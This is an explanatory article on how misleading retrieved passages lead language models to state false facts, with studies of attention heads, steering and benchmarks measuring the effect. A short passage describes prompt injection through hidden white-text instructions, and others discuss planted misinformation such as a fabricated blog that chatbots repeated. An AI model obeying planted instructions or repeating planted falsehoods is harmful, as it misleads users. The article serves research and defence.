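# How misleading retrieved passages make language models state false facts, and how to measure it

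## What the failure is and how it differs from other errors

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of training text. What it learned in training and can state unaided is called its parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge stays fixed once training ends. The usual way around this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches texts relevant to the question and the model writes its answer with those texts in its prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. When one of the fetched texts is wrong, the answer often repeats the error, even when the model would have answered correctly without any texts.

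### From question to answer

Before any questions arrive, the system's operator splits a collection of documents into short pieces and stores them in an index. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. When a question arrives, the retriever scores the pieces against it and returns the best few. In Lewis and colleagues' system, the retriever turned the question and every piece into vectors and picked the pieces whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. The system then puts the retrieved pieces, called passages, into the prompt with the question, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer from that prompt. Later systems rewrite the question first, or let the model decide when to search, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the same stages in all of them.

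Without retrieved passages, a model cannot answer questions about material it never trained on, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Further training is often impossible because the model's owner does not release its parameters, and where it is possible, it can damage the model's existing abilities. Tang and colleagues add that a model working from memory invents answers and cannot cite sources for the correct ones.

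In an invented example, someone asks an assistant what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The model's closed-book answer, given without any retrieved passages, is 1932, which is correct. But the system searches anyway, and the top result is a travel blog that says "The bridge opened in 1923." The blog scores highly because it is on topic and matches the question almost word for word; the score doesn't depend on whether the date is true. The system adds this sentence to the prompt, and the assistant replies that the bridge opened in 1923, perhaps with a link to the blog.

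### The definition

That answer is false, a retrieved passage supplied the falsehood, and the model would have answered differently if that passage alone had been removed from the prompt. The failure requires all three conditions.

A more exact definition adapts the notation of *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Let q be the question, C the set of passages, and a = M(q, C) the system's answer. Let y(a) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let b be the answer that passage c supports. The failure occurs when y(a) = 0, a = b, and M(q, C without c) ≠ a.

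Comparing answers with and without the passage is the difficult part in practice. If the model would have said 1923 anyway, the blog didn't cause the error. If two blogs give the same wrong date, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged and makes both look harmless, so the comparison has to remove every passage that contains the claim. A different answer without the blog need not be correct, since the model might decline to answer or give another wrong year.

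A misleading passage can cause this failure even when the model had no correct belief for it to displace. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records that a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated as true. One invented fact was that the journalist was great at eating hot dogs. No model could have had a correct belief about that beforehand, but the failure is the same because without the post there would have been nothing to repeat. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist said this is worse than ordinary search-engine trickery because people can discount a boast they read on the boaster's own website, whereas an AI answer only sometimes comes with a link.

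### Other routes to the same wrong answer

"1923" could reach the user in several other ways, and on the screen they would all look alike.

The model might have made up the number 1923 without any passage mentioning it. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though many use the word for every kind of error. It can still happen when the model is given passages. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) cites RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 annotated answers from retrieval-augmented systems, in which unsupported statements remained common.

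The retriever might instead have missed the page with the correct date. That page is in the index, but the search returns pages about ferries and the Opera House, so the generator has to guess. The error then comes from missing evidence, not from a passage that put the wrong year into the prompt, and the remedy is better search.

A generator can also misread a true passage. Suppose the blog had said that work began in 1923 and the bridge opened in 1932, but the generator gave 1923 as the opening year. Deleting the passage would probably fix this answer too, so comparing answers with and without the passage does not distinguish a misreading from a falsehood repeated from the passage. Someone has to read the passage to check whether it contains the falsehood.

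Finally, a page can carry hidden instructions, for example a line in white type telling any AI system that reads it to give the year as 1923. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The planted line works as a command, while the blog's sentence works as evidence, and the difference matters for defence: a filter that strips out commands leaves a plain false sentence untouched. (Practitioners who diagnose wrong answers use finer categories than these.)

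### Kinds of bad passage

From here on, a misleading passage means one that is on topic and states or suggests a false answer to the question asked. The simplest kind is outright false, like the travel blog. How common such passages are depends a good deal on where you look. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 458 questions through Google Search and had trained annotators read the results. They found misinformation in the results for only 5 questions. One of these asked for the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, and a page gave the date of the last episode. They attribute the low number to search engines pushing bad pages out of the top ten. They also warn that they chose the questions for other purposes, so the share doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter misinformation. The hot dog post still got through, perhaps because there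 was no better page on the subject to rank above it.

Outdated passages, which were once true, were far more common in the same study, appearing in 62 of the 458 cases. For example, one search for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage returned pages giving 35, 37 and 38. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) focused on outdated passages. It compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Retrieving the outdated fact alongside the current one cut performance by at least 20%. Outdated passages alone did more harm than retrieving nothing relevant, because models given nothing relevant tended to answer that they did not know. These results are more worrying because the prompts already included the current date and the date each document was last modified. The largest model tested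 was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

Some passages are true but don't answer the question. An accurate page about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began still puts "1923" next to the bridge's name. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) treats passages that are related to the question but irrelevant to its answer as a separate problem, and finds that the ones the retriever ranks higher are more likely to distract the model.

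Whether such a passage misleads the generator or the generator misreads it is a judgement call. A workable rule is to ask what an attentive person would take from the passage. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model's reading to label the documents in RAGuard, a set of 2,648 political claims with 16,331 Reddit documents. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 one document at a time, asked it whether the claim was true, and labelled the document misleading if GPT-4 got the verdict wrong. This method scales well and catches slanted framing that contains no outright falsehood, but it ties the label to one model's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues report that people can typically resolve these cases easily, so under the attentive-person rule, some of the 1,812 documents labelled misleading would count as misread by GPT-4.

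Passages can also contradict each other. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, count passages as conflicting if answering the question from each one alone produces more than one answer. For about 25% of their questions, all of which had a single factual answer, Google's top ten results supported more than one. For example, search results for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s. One annotator judged each question, and an expert check found decent but not close agreement (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.615).

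The 25% is consistent with the 5 cases in 458 because Liu and colleagues counted every difference between answers, whatever its cause. Cattan and colleagues separated the causes and found that many differences involve no error. In 115 of their cases, the sources gave compatible answers about different things, and in another 115, the sources disagreed on a matter of opinion or unsettled research.

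### Kinds of conflict

Researchers use the term knowledge conflict for any contradiction among the sources a model draws on. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, describe three types. A passage can contradict the model's parametric knowledge, as the blog contradicts 1932. Two passages can contradict each other. Parametric knowledge can also contradict itself, so that the model gives a different year when the question is rephrased. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this third type to conflicting training data and counts only two notable earlier studies of it. It deserves more attention because the definition of the failure depends on what the model would have said without the passage, and a model that contradicts itself has no single answer to compare with.

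When a retrieved passage contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, either one may be wrong. Xu and colleagues describe two causes of such conflicts. If the world has changed since training, the passage is right, but if someone has put misinformation into the documents, the passage is wrong. A rule that always favours one side will fail in one of these situations.

### Faithful but false

Two words keep the possible outcomes apart. An answer is faithful if its passages support it, and factual if it is true of the world. The bridge example can fill all four combinations:

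| | Faithful: the passages support the answer | Unfaithful: the passages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | The page gives 1932; the answer is 1932 | The page gives 1923; the answer is 1932 |
| **False** | The page gives 1923; the answer is 1923 | The page gives 1932; the answer is 1930 |

This failure belongs in the bottom-left cell, where answers are faithful to the passages but false. A quality check that tests only whether the passages support the answer will therefore pass every instance of it. The cell can also contain false answers that the model would have given without the passages.

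*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) defines factual hallucination as departure from world knowledge and faithfulness hallucination as departure from the supplied context, which matches the table, but it swaps the two terms a few pages later. Because the terms are easy to confuse, it helps to check which meaning an author intends before comparing figures.

### Which behaviour is right

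People who build these systems disagree about whether a model should follow a passage it has reason to doubt. Some think it should, and FaithEval is the clearest example of that view. Its counterfactual part has about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions. For each, Ming and colleagues had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong option. In a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the fabricated evidence is that wood is magnetic, and "wood is magnetic" is scored as correct. Models are instructed to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

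GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without any context. With the fabricated context, it gave the answer that the context supports 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues treat this as a serious shortfall, since people given a sample of the same contexts found the supported answer 95% of the time. A reader worried about false web pages would instead want the model's score to be lower. So a high score on this part of FaithEval is no evidence that a model resists misinformation, and if anything suggests that it doesn't.

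The benchmark's other two parts are less controversial, because both reward a model for reporting a problem. In one, the context lacks the needed evidence and the correct reply is "unknown". Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original contexts, but only 7.4% in this part. In the other, two documents disagree and the correct reply is "conflict". OpenAI's GPT-4 models gave that reply 89% of the time on average, and the Phi-3 models 6%.

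The case for following retrieved documents is stronger than the magnetic wood example suggests. Retrieval exists to supply what the model lacks, so a model that overrules its passages whenever they disagree with its memory defeats the purpose. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the leaders correctly with an index from the matching year, and 12% or less with an index from the other year. An operator wants the answers to change with the documents after an election, but the same behavior makes a model follow the travel blog.

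Some developers train for this behaviour directly. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) says that models too often ignore their passages, and offers 99,094 training examples in which a program has replaced the true answer in a text with another name of the same type. The examples are meant to teach the model to prefer the altered text. Someone testing for the failure could build nearly the same dataset and count answers that follow the altered text as errors.

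The opposing view is that the model should give the reader correct answers even when the context is false. Huang and colleagues call their version situated faithfulness and measure it by averaging accuracy on true contexts and accuracy on false ones. Because a false context doesn't supply the correct answer, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly closed-book can reach at most 70% on false contexts, and so at most 85% overall. Zeng and colleagues likewise expect a model to reason through misleading evidence to the right verdict. This position is weakest for private or recent information, where the model has no stored answer to compare with the passage, or only an outdated one.

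*FaithfulRAG* (2025) names two opposite errors, rigid adherence to parametric knowledge and blind acceptance of flawed contexts, and criticizes earlier methods for reducing one by increasing the other. Cattan and colleagues propose that a model prefer the newest source when information is outdated, report both sides neutrally when opinions differ, and disregard the source when it is misinformation. That seems sensible, but it requires the model to identify which kind of conflict it is facing. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that how much a model relies on a passage also depends on the task.

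Jin and colleagues let the user decide. They run the same questions and passages under two instructions. STRICT tells the model to answer strictly from the context, while TRUTH tells it to treat the context as possibly misleading and put factual correctness first. They argue that no fixed policy can serve both. This settles much of the dispute when users state what they want, but most don't. Someone who uploads a contract and asks about its notice period presumably wants the contract followed, and someone who asks when a bridge opened wants the year it opened. If the second person had asked what year the blog gives, 1923 would be the correct answer and there would be no failure.

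## How a false passage becomes a false answer inside the model

A language model given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" can answer London, which is in the prompt, or Warsaw, which is stored in its parameters. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 such prompts by pairing each country with other countries' capitals. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the false city 26% of the time, the true one 43% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases. In these prompts, a single false sentence stands in for the retrieved passages, and this simplicity makes it possible to trace both candidate answers through the network.

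### The running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 24 of them in Pythia-1.4B. Every layer computes two updates for each token's vector, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward network, and adds both:

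new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The layers only add to the vector at each position, so the vector is a running sum of everything written there so far. After the last layer, the model compares the sum at the prompt's final position with every token in its vocabulary to give each token a score, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

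Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the final position takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions in the prompt, transforms it, and adds the result to the final position's vector. If most of the weight falls on "London" and the transformation keeps the word recognisable, the head raises the logit for London. The head can copy the word this way even if the sentence around it is false.

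Feed-forward networks work on one position at a time. Each has thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron adds a contribution to the sum when it detects a particular pattern in the vector. Training can turn these neurons into a lookup table, so that at "Poland" the early networks add facts associated with Poland. Recall also requires heads to carry the fact to the final position. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 small that carry the country's name there. One of these heads can also convert the name into the capital while moving it. When the researchers applied that head's weights to a country's vector and read the result as words, correct capitals appeared among the top five.

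Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL, a few layers at a time, and recorded how the answer's probability changed. They found that the final position picks up the question in the early and middle layers, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("Poland"), and picks up an answer in the later layers. Blocking attention to the passage's "London" made the remembered answer more probable, and blocking attention to the passage's "Poland" made that answer less probable, so the passage contributes to both candidate answers. When the prompt held a true sentence as well as the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. The blocking tests suggest that it copied this answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it, which is the same way it takes false answers from false passages.

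### The log-probability difference

To see which candidate is ahead, researchers track one number:

Δ = log P(London) − log P(Warsaw)

When Δ is positive, the passage's answer is more probable than the remembered one. (Some papers subtract in the opposite order.) The model computes a token's probability by raising *e* to its logit and dividing by a total that is the same for every token. That total cancels when the log probabilities are subtracted, leaving Δ = logit(London) − logit(Warsaw). Each logit is the inner product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that token. The final vector is the sum of what each component wrote to the final position, so Δ is also a sum, with one term per component. Yu and colleagues split Δ further into terms for individual attention heads, of which Pythia-1.4B has 384.

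The split is approximate. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the terms add up exactly only if the rescaling is held fixed. Each term also leaves out indirect effects. If one head changes what a later head does, that effect is counted only in the later head's term.

Here is a toy case with invented numbers:

| Component | Adds to London's logit | Adds to Warsaw's logit | Contribution to Δ |
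|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head A | 3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Copying head B | 1.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Recall head | 0.2 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

With Δ at 1.5, London is *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as Warsaw. A system that always outputs the most probable token will answer London, even though recall worked and added 3 points in Warsaw's favour. Without the passage, the copying terms disappear, Δ falls to −3, and Warsaw is about 20 times as probable as London. Halving the two copying terms would lower Δ to −0.75, so the answer would also be Warsaw. A count of wrong answers depends only on whether Δ is above or below zero, so it can change sharply after a small internal change or not at all after a large one.

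In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 real models and found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network.

### Switching heads off

A term in the sum records what a component wrote, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. To find out, researchers change the component and run the model again.

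Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of one attention head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B by −0.7. Answers naming the false city rose from 26% to 86%, and answers naming the true city fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising true answers only to 50%. The head mostly promotes geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on a broader set of facts, where both true and false answers became rarer.

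Jin, Cao and colleagues extended this to eight models of up to 13 billion parameters, and sorted the influential heads into "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "context heads", which promote the passage's answer. They identified these heads by patching, which means running the model on one prompt while substituting activations (the numbers a component outputs) recorded on another. The second prompt had a blank marker in place of the false capital. If substituting one head's output from that run lowers the preference for the false answer, the head was helping to copy it. They then switched off the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. On the capitals prompts, this could raise the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. The effect was much smaller on 1,000 ordinary questions with five retrieved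 passages each, where switching off heads that worked against the passages improved recall of the correct answer by an average of 6.2%.

Later work has undermined much of the division between memory heads and context heads, partly by raising doubts about what the memory heads do. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found two heads in GPT-2 small that strongly supported the true answer, and switching off both cut true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. But these heads attended mainly to the false word in the prompt, so they may simply suppress copying rather than recall the true fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports signs that one of the two also suppresses the copying of true statements. If so, turning up such heads would protect a system from false passages but also make it worse at using correct ones.

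A bigger problem is that an attention head's role can change with the style of the passage. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2B the same kind of false claim as a single sentence and as a coherent paragraph with supporting detail. They switched off heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer in the single-sentence case. With the paragraph, removing either of two of those heads lowered the probability instead. The effect of removing one of them went from +0.13 to −0.17. Because retrieved text varies in style, a role assigned to a head from tests on one style of passage may be wrong for another.

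The effects of switching off heads aren't additive either. With the coherent paragraph, the probability of the true answer in Gemma-2B was 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten brought it back down to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to a head's function depending on what earlier components have written. When an early head is switched off, a later head that had been copying may begin to recall the fact, and switching off that head too loses it.

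Even so, Gemma-2B retained most of the true answers that it stopped giving after reading a coherent false paragraph. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it gave the true answer in 0.2% of cases after reading such a paragraph, and a more elaborate intervention by Li and colleagues raised that to 73.4%.

### Neurons that hold copying back

Some neurons are involved as well as attention heads. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, a handful of neurons in the last feed-forward network. Their outputs lie mostly in directions that barely affect the order of the logits, and they mainly change how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. There were hints in earlier work that these neurons restrain copying. To test this, Tighidet and colleagues fixed the neurons' outputs at their average values and compared the effect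 with that of doing the same to 100 random sets of other neurons in the same network.

In Phi-1.5, intervening on 12 selected entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more than intervening on about 99% of the random sets of neurons did. Of the answers that had come from memory, 0.4% switched to the passage, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% became copies of the passage, compared with 0.3%. The result was similar in GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B and weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Entropy neurons probably restrain copying, but they affect very few answers.

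### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Yu and colleagues found it easier to push a model towards the passage than towards its memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a similar asymmetry by adding a vector to the running sum, a technique called steering. To obtain the vector, they wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica), one sentence placed the ridge in the Americas and the other mentioned the Americas while discussing heirloom seeds. They averaged the model's activations over thousands of sentences of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector should make the model either copy from a passage or treat it as irrelevant, depending on the vector's sign.

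The experiment covered three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. A push of strength 3 was enough to induce copying, whether applied at the subject, the false answer or the last token, and it did little harm to fluency. Restoring recall took a push of strength 30, worked only at the false answer's token, and made the output noticeably less fluent. When it worked, attention to the false answer dropped, attention to the subject rose, and the remembered answer overtook the copied one.

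"Easier" here refers to the size of the push, the choice of positions and the cost in fluency, not to the success rate. On one set of questions, the stronger push raised the share of true answers from near zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B, 74% in T5Gemma-2B and 25% in OLMo-2-1B. The success rate for copying is unclear because the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about whether 34% for Gemma2-2B is the copying rate after the push or the recall rate before it. Farahani and colleagues also instructed the models to copy an answer from the context whenever it contained one, which they acknowledge may have affected their measurements. The much older Pythia experiment points the same way, which makes the asymmetry more believable.

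### Outvoted or prevented

In the toy case, the model recalls the true answer at full strength but still outputs the passage's answer. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) propose in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that the passage partly prevents recall. They gave a false text statement to models that accept both images and text, then asked about a person, building or artwork that was either named or pictured. Gemma-3-12B gave the country it remembered in 2% of cases when the question named a building and in 83% when it showed a picture of the building.

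To explain the gap, the researchers blocked attention from the named subject to the false statement, and the models shifted sharply towards the remembered answer. When they repeated the block but restored the feed-forward outputs recorded in an ordinary run, most of the shift disappeared. So in the ordinary run, attention to the passage weakened the output of the feed-forward networks that would have supplied the fact. When the subject is shown in a picture instead, the model needs more layers to identify it, and by then those networks have already added the fact.

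The two accounts are partly compatible. The sum still determines the output, but on Paraselli and colleagues' account the recall terms are smaller when a false passage is present. A small recall term in a decomposition could therefore mean either that the model never learned the fact or that the passage kept the fact from being added. Only a run without the passage can distinguish the two.

### What training adds

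Ordinary training on text already produces both copying and recall, since each helps to predict the next word. Li and colleagues showed mathematically how one head can end up doing both jobs. Their model has two layers with one head each and learns two tasks: producing the stored answer for a subject, and repeating whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. When a prompt invites both, copying wins if

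exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

Here C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the copied word and the stored answer. In a simplified version, they proved that standard training leads to such a head. The two tasks conflict only after training, when a prompt calls for both.

Many developers then train their models further to answer from supplied documents, as with the altered texts of Faithfulness-QA. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared nine training recipes on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, had the largest effect. Among replies that gave either the passage's answer or the remembered one, it raised the share that followed the passage from 59% to 96% on questions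 like those it trained on. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 45% to 97%. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of conflict between passage and memory had a moderate effect. Five recipes based on reinforcement learning had little effect, but most of them rewarded correct answers on clean questions and never directly rewarded following a passage against memory.

Rewarding a model for using its documents seems mostly to strengthen copying it could already do, without requiring new components. Gupta and Gupta found that seven or eight of the eight most influential heads in each trained model they examined were the same as before training. They also reproduced 35% of the gain from preference training by taking a steering vector from the untrained model and adding it to that same model.

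General instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, can instead make a model less likely to follow a short falsehood. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after this tuning. Given a one-sentence falsehood, the untuned models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned ones 22% to 37%. But when the same falsehood came as a coherent passage, the tuned models still followed it 88% to 99% of the time. The same heads mattered before and after tuning. Switching off five context heads cut the rate of following one-sentence falsehoods by 31 to 83 percentage points in the untuned models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones, while switching off random heads had almost no effect.

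This resistance to short falsehoods does little to help a retrieval system, because retrieved passages are usually connected prose. The resistance may also not be general, because Pandere and colleagues gave the tuned models raw text without the chat formatting they normally receive, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that training after the initial stage made some model families rely more on memory and others more on the passage.

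### From small open models to commercial ones

These experiments need access to a model's parameters, which the owners of the large commercial models keep private. Most of the interventions above used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, some of them from 2019. They also used prompts with one false claim and an answer one or two words long, while a deployed system may read dozens of passages that disagree with each other.

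The additive arithmetic should carry over to any transformer, but the maps of particular heads probably won't. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main GPT-2 findings but found much less specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B. That model is still small by current standards, and the trend gives no reason to expect a commercial system to have one head that flips its answers. Paraselli and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their mechanism holds in much larger proprietary systems.

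Many commercial models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives both the passage and the stored fact more chances to affect the result. The limited evidence on this is mixed. When Paraselli and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning about named subjects, the share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 15% in Gemma-3-12B but fell from 32% to 2.5% in Ministral-3-8B.

A tester without access to the model's parameters can still compute Δ with and without the passage if the provider returns token probabilities. The change in Δ shows how much the passage influenced the model, even when the answer stays the same. The tester would need the parameters to separate the effect of copying from the effect of recall.

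## When a model follows a false passage and when it keeps its own answer

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept the answer they had learned in training when a passage contradicted it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models nearly always switched to the passage's answer. Much of the disagreement comes from the different ways the two teams made their false passages.

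### Swapping a name and writing a new passage

Longpre and colleagues took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and had a program replace every mention of the answer with another name, usually of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

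M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of answers that give the original name, and p(substitute) is the share that give the substitute name. The ratio excludes answers that give neither name.

The main model was a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned on the Natural Questions dataset. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. So the answers the model kept were mostly ones it had learned during fine-tuning, which has little counterpart in a test of a general-purpose assistant.

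Xie and colleagues asked eight models questions without any passages and had each model write background text supporting its answer. They then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer, and used another model to check that the passage did support it. They dropped questions where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, because its belief didn't seem firm. In the test, models chose between the remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". When the prompt contained two passages contradicting the remembered answer and none supporting it, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of short factual questions built from Wikidata, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

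Xie and colleagues also ran the name-swapping method on the same models, which gives the cleanest comparison. With swapped names, the models tended to keep their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. One altered text read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. After a name swap, the rest of the text still points to the original answer, and Xie and colleagues suggest that models detect the mismatch.

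A passage written from scratch has no such leftovers, but it differs from a name swap in other ways. One of ChatGPT's passages gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It used the name twice, referred to an official government website, and mentioned a royal palace and some museums. Repetition, apparent authority and detail could each account for part of the effect, so the experiment shows that how a passage is written matters a great deal, but not which of these features matter.

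These figures also don't measure how often a false passage displaced a correct answer, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that the models had answered wrongly. GPT-4 got only about half of the PopQA questions right closed-book. When a model misremembered who produced the film *The Cardinal*, for example, the contradicting passage gave the true answer.

The basic finding has held up, though. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the share of answers that followed the text rose in all 31 models they tested, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19).

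Models kept their remembered answer much more often when Xie and colleagues added a passage that supported it. A false passage is therefore most likely to mislead a model when the search returns no passage that supports the correct answer. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65.4% with one passage on each side and 50.3% with two contradicting passages and one supporting passage. ChatGPT's ratios were 43.0% and 30.0%. The order of the passages mattered a lot for some models. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 82.8% when the contradicting passage came first and 33.3% when it came second, while GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

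### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies seem inconsistent because they tested three different situations. A model may be given a contradicting document alone, given one when its own answer is already under consideration, or told which source to use. The paper summarizes the disagreement between two earlier studies by saying that models kept their answers 47% of the time in one and followed the document 96% of the time in the other. But Longpre and colleagues' ratio varied too much between sets of questions for a single figure to represent it well.

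The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, five models and 9,970 calls. The questions fell into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and stated it as fact, for example in a sentence naming the wrong director for a film.

In the simplest condition, this sentence came just before the question. In another, the prompt first included a reminder of the model's closed-book answer. The strongest version was a conversation in which the model's closed-book answer appeared as its previous reply. The next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed, then repeated the question. In a smaller test on 100 of the questions, the prompt specified which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

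| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer in an earlier turn | Same, least-viewed subjects | Same, most-viewed subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
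| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

The rates in the first column are less alarming than they look, because they cover all 450 questions, and the models answered only 40% to 62% of these correctly closed-book. Following a document is fairly sensible when a model doesn't know the answer. The condition that only told the model its earlier answer provides better evidence, because the paper separates those results by whether that answer was right. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 98.2% of the questions it had got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong, so knowing the answer made almost no difference. Claude's figures were 93.2% and 95.4%. Only Llama was noticeably less likely to give the false answer when it had been right, doing so on 57% of those questions and 83% of the others.

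Most of the models followed the false passage less often when their earlier answer appeared as a real conversational turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to competition between the document and the model's commitment to its earlier answer. The message saying that a new source disagreed may also have contributed, since the other conditions had no such warning. Part of DeepSeek's large drop came from hedging, as it gave neither answer 25.5% of the time.

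A regression on the conversational condition estimated the effect of a fact's popularity:

log(odds of following the sentence) = a + b × log(page views + 1)

The value of b was between −0.38 and −0.50 for the five models, which means that each one-unit rise in the logarithm cut the odds by 31% to 40%. At Claude's value of −0.39, and assuming natural logarithms, a tenfold rise in page views would turn odds of 20 to 1 into about 8 to 1. The number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough measure of how unsettled its facts are, added nothing to the prediction. The effect was shaky for Gemini and disappeared when the analysis included answers that matched neither name. (The paper's discussion says that GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 94.6% of the time even on well-known facts, but its results give that figure for the obscure ones.)

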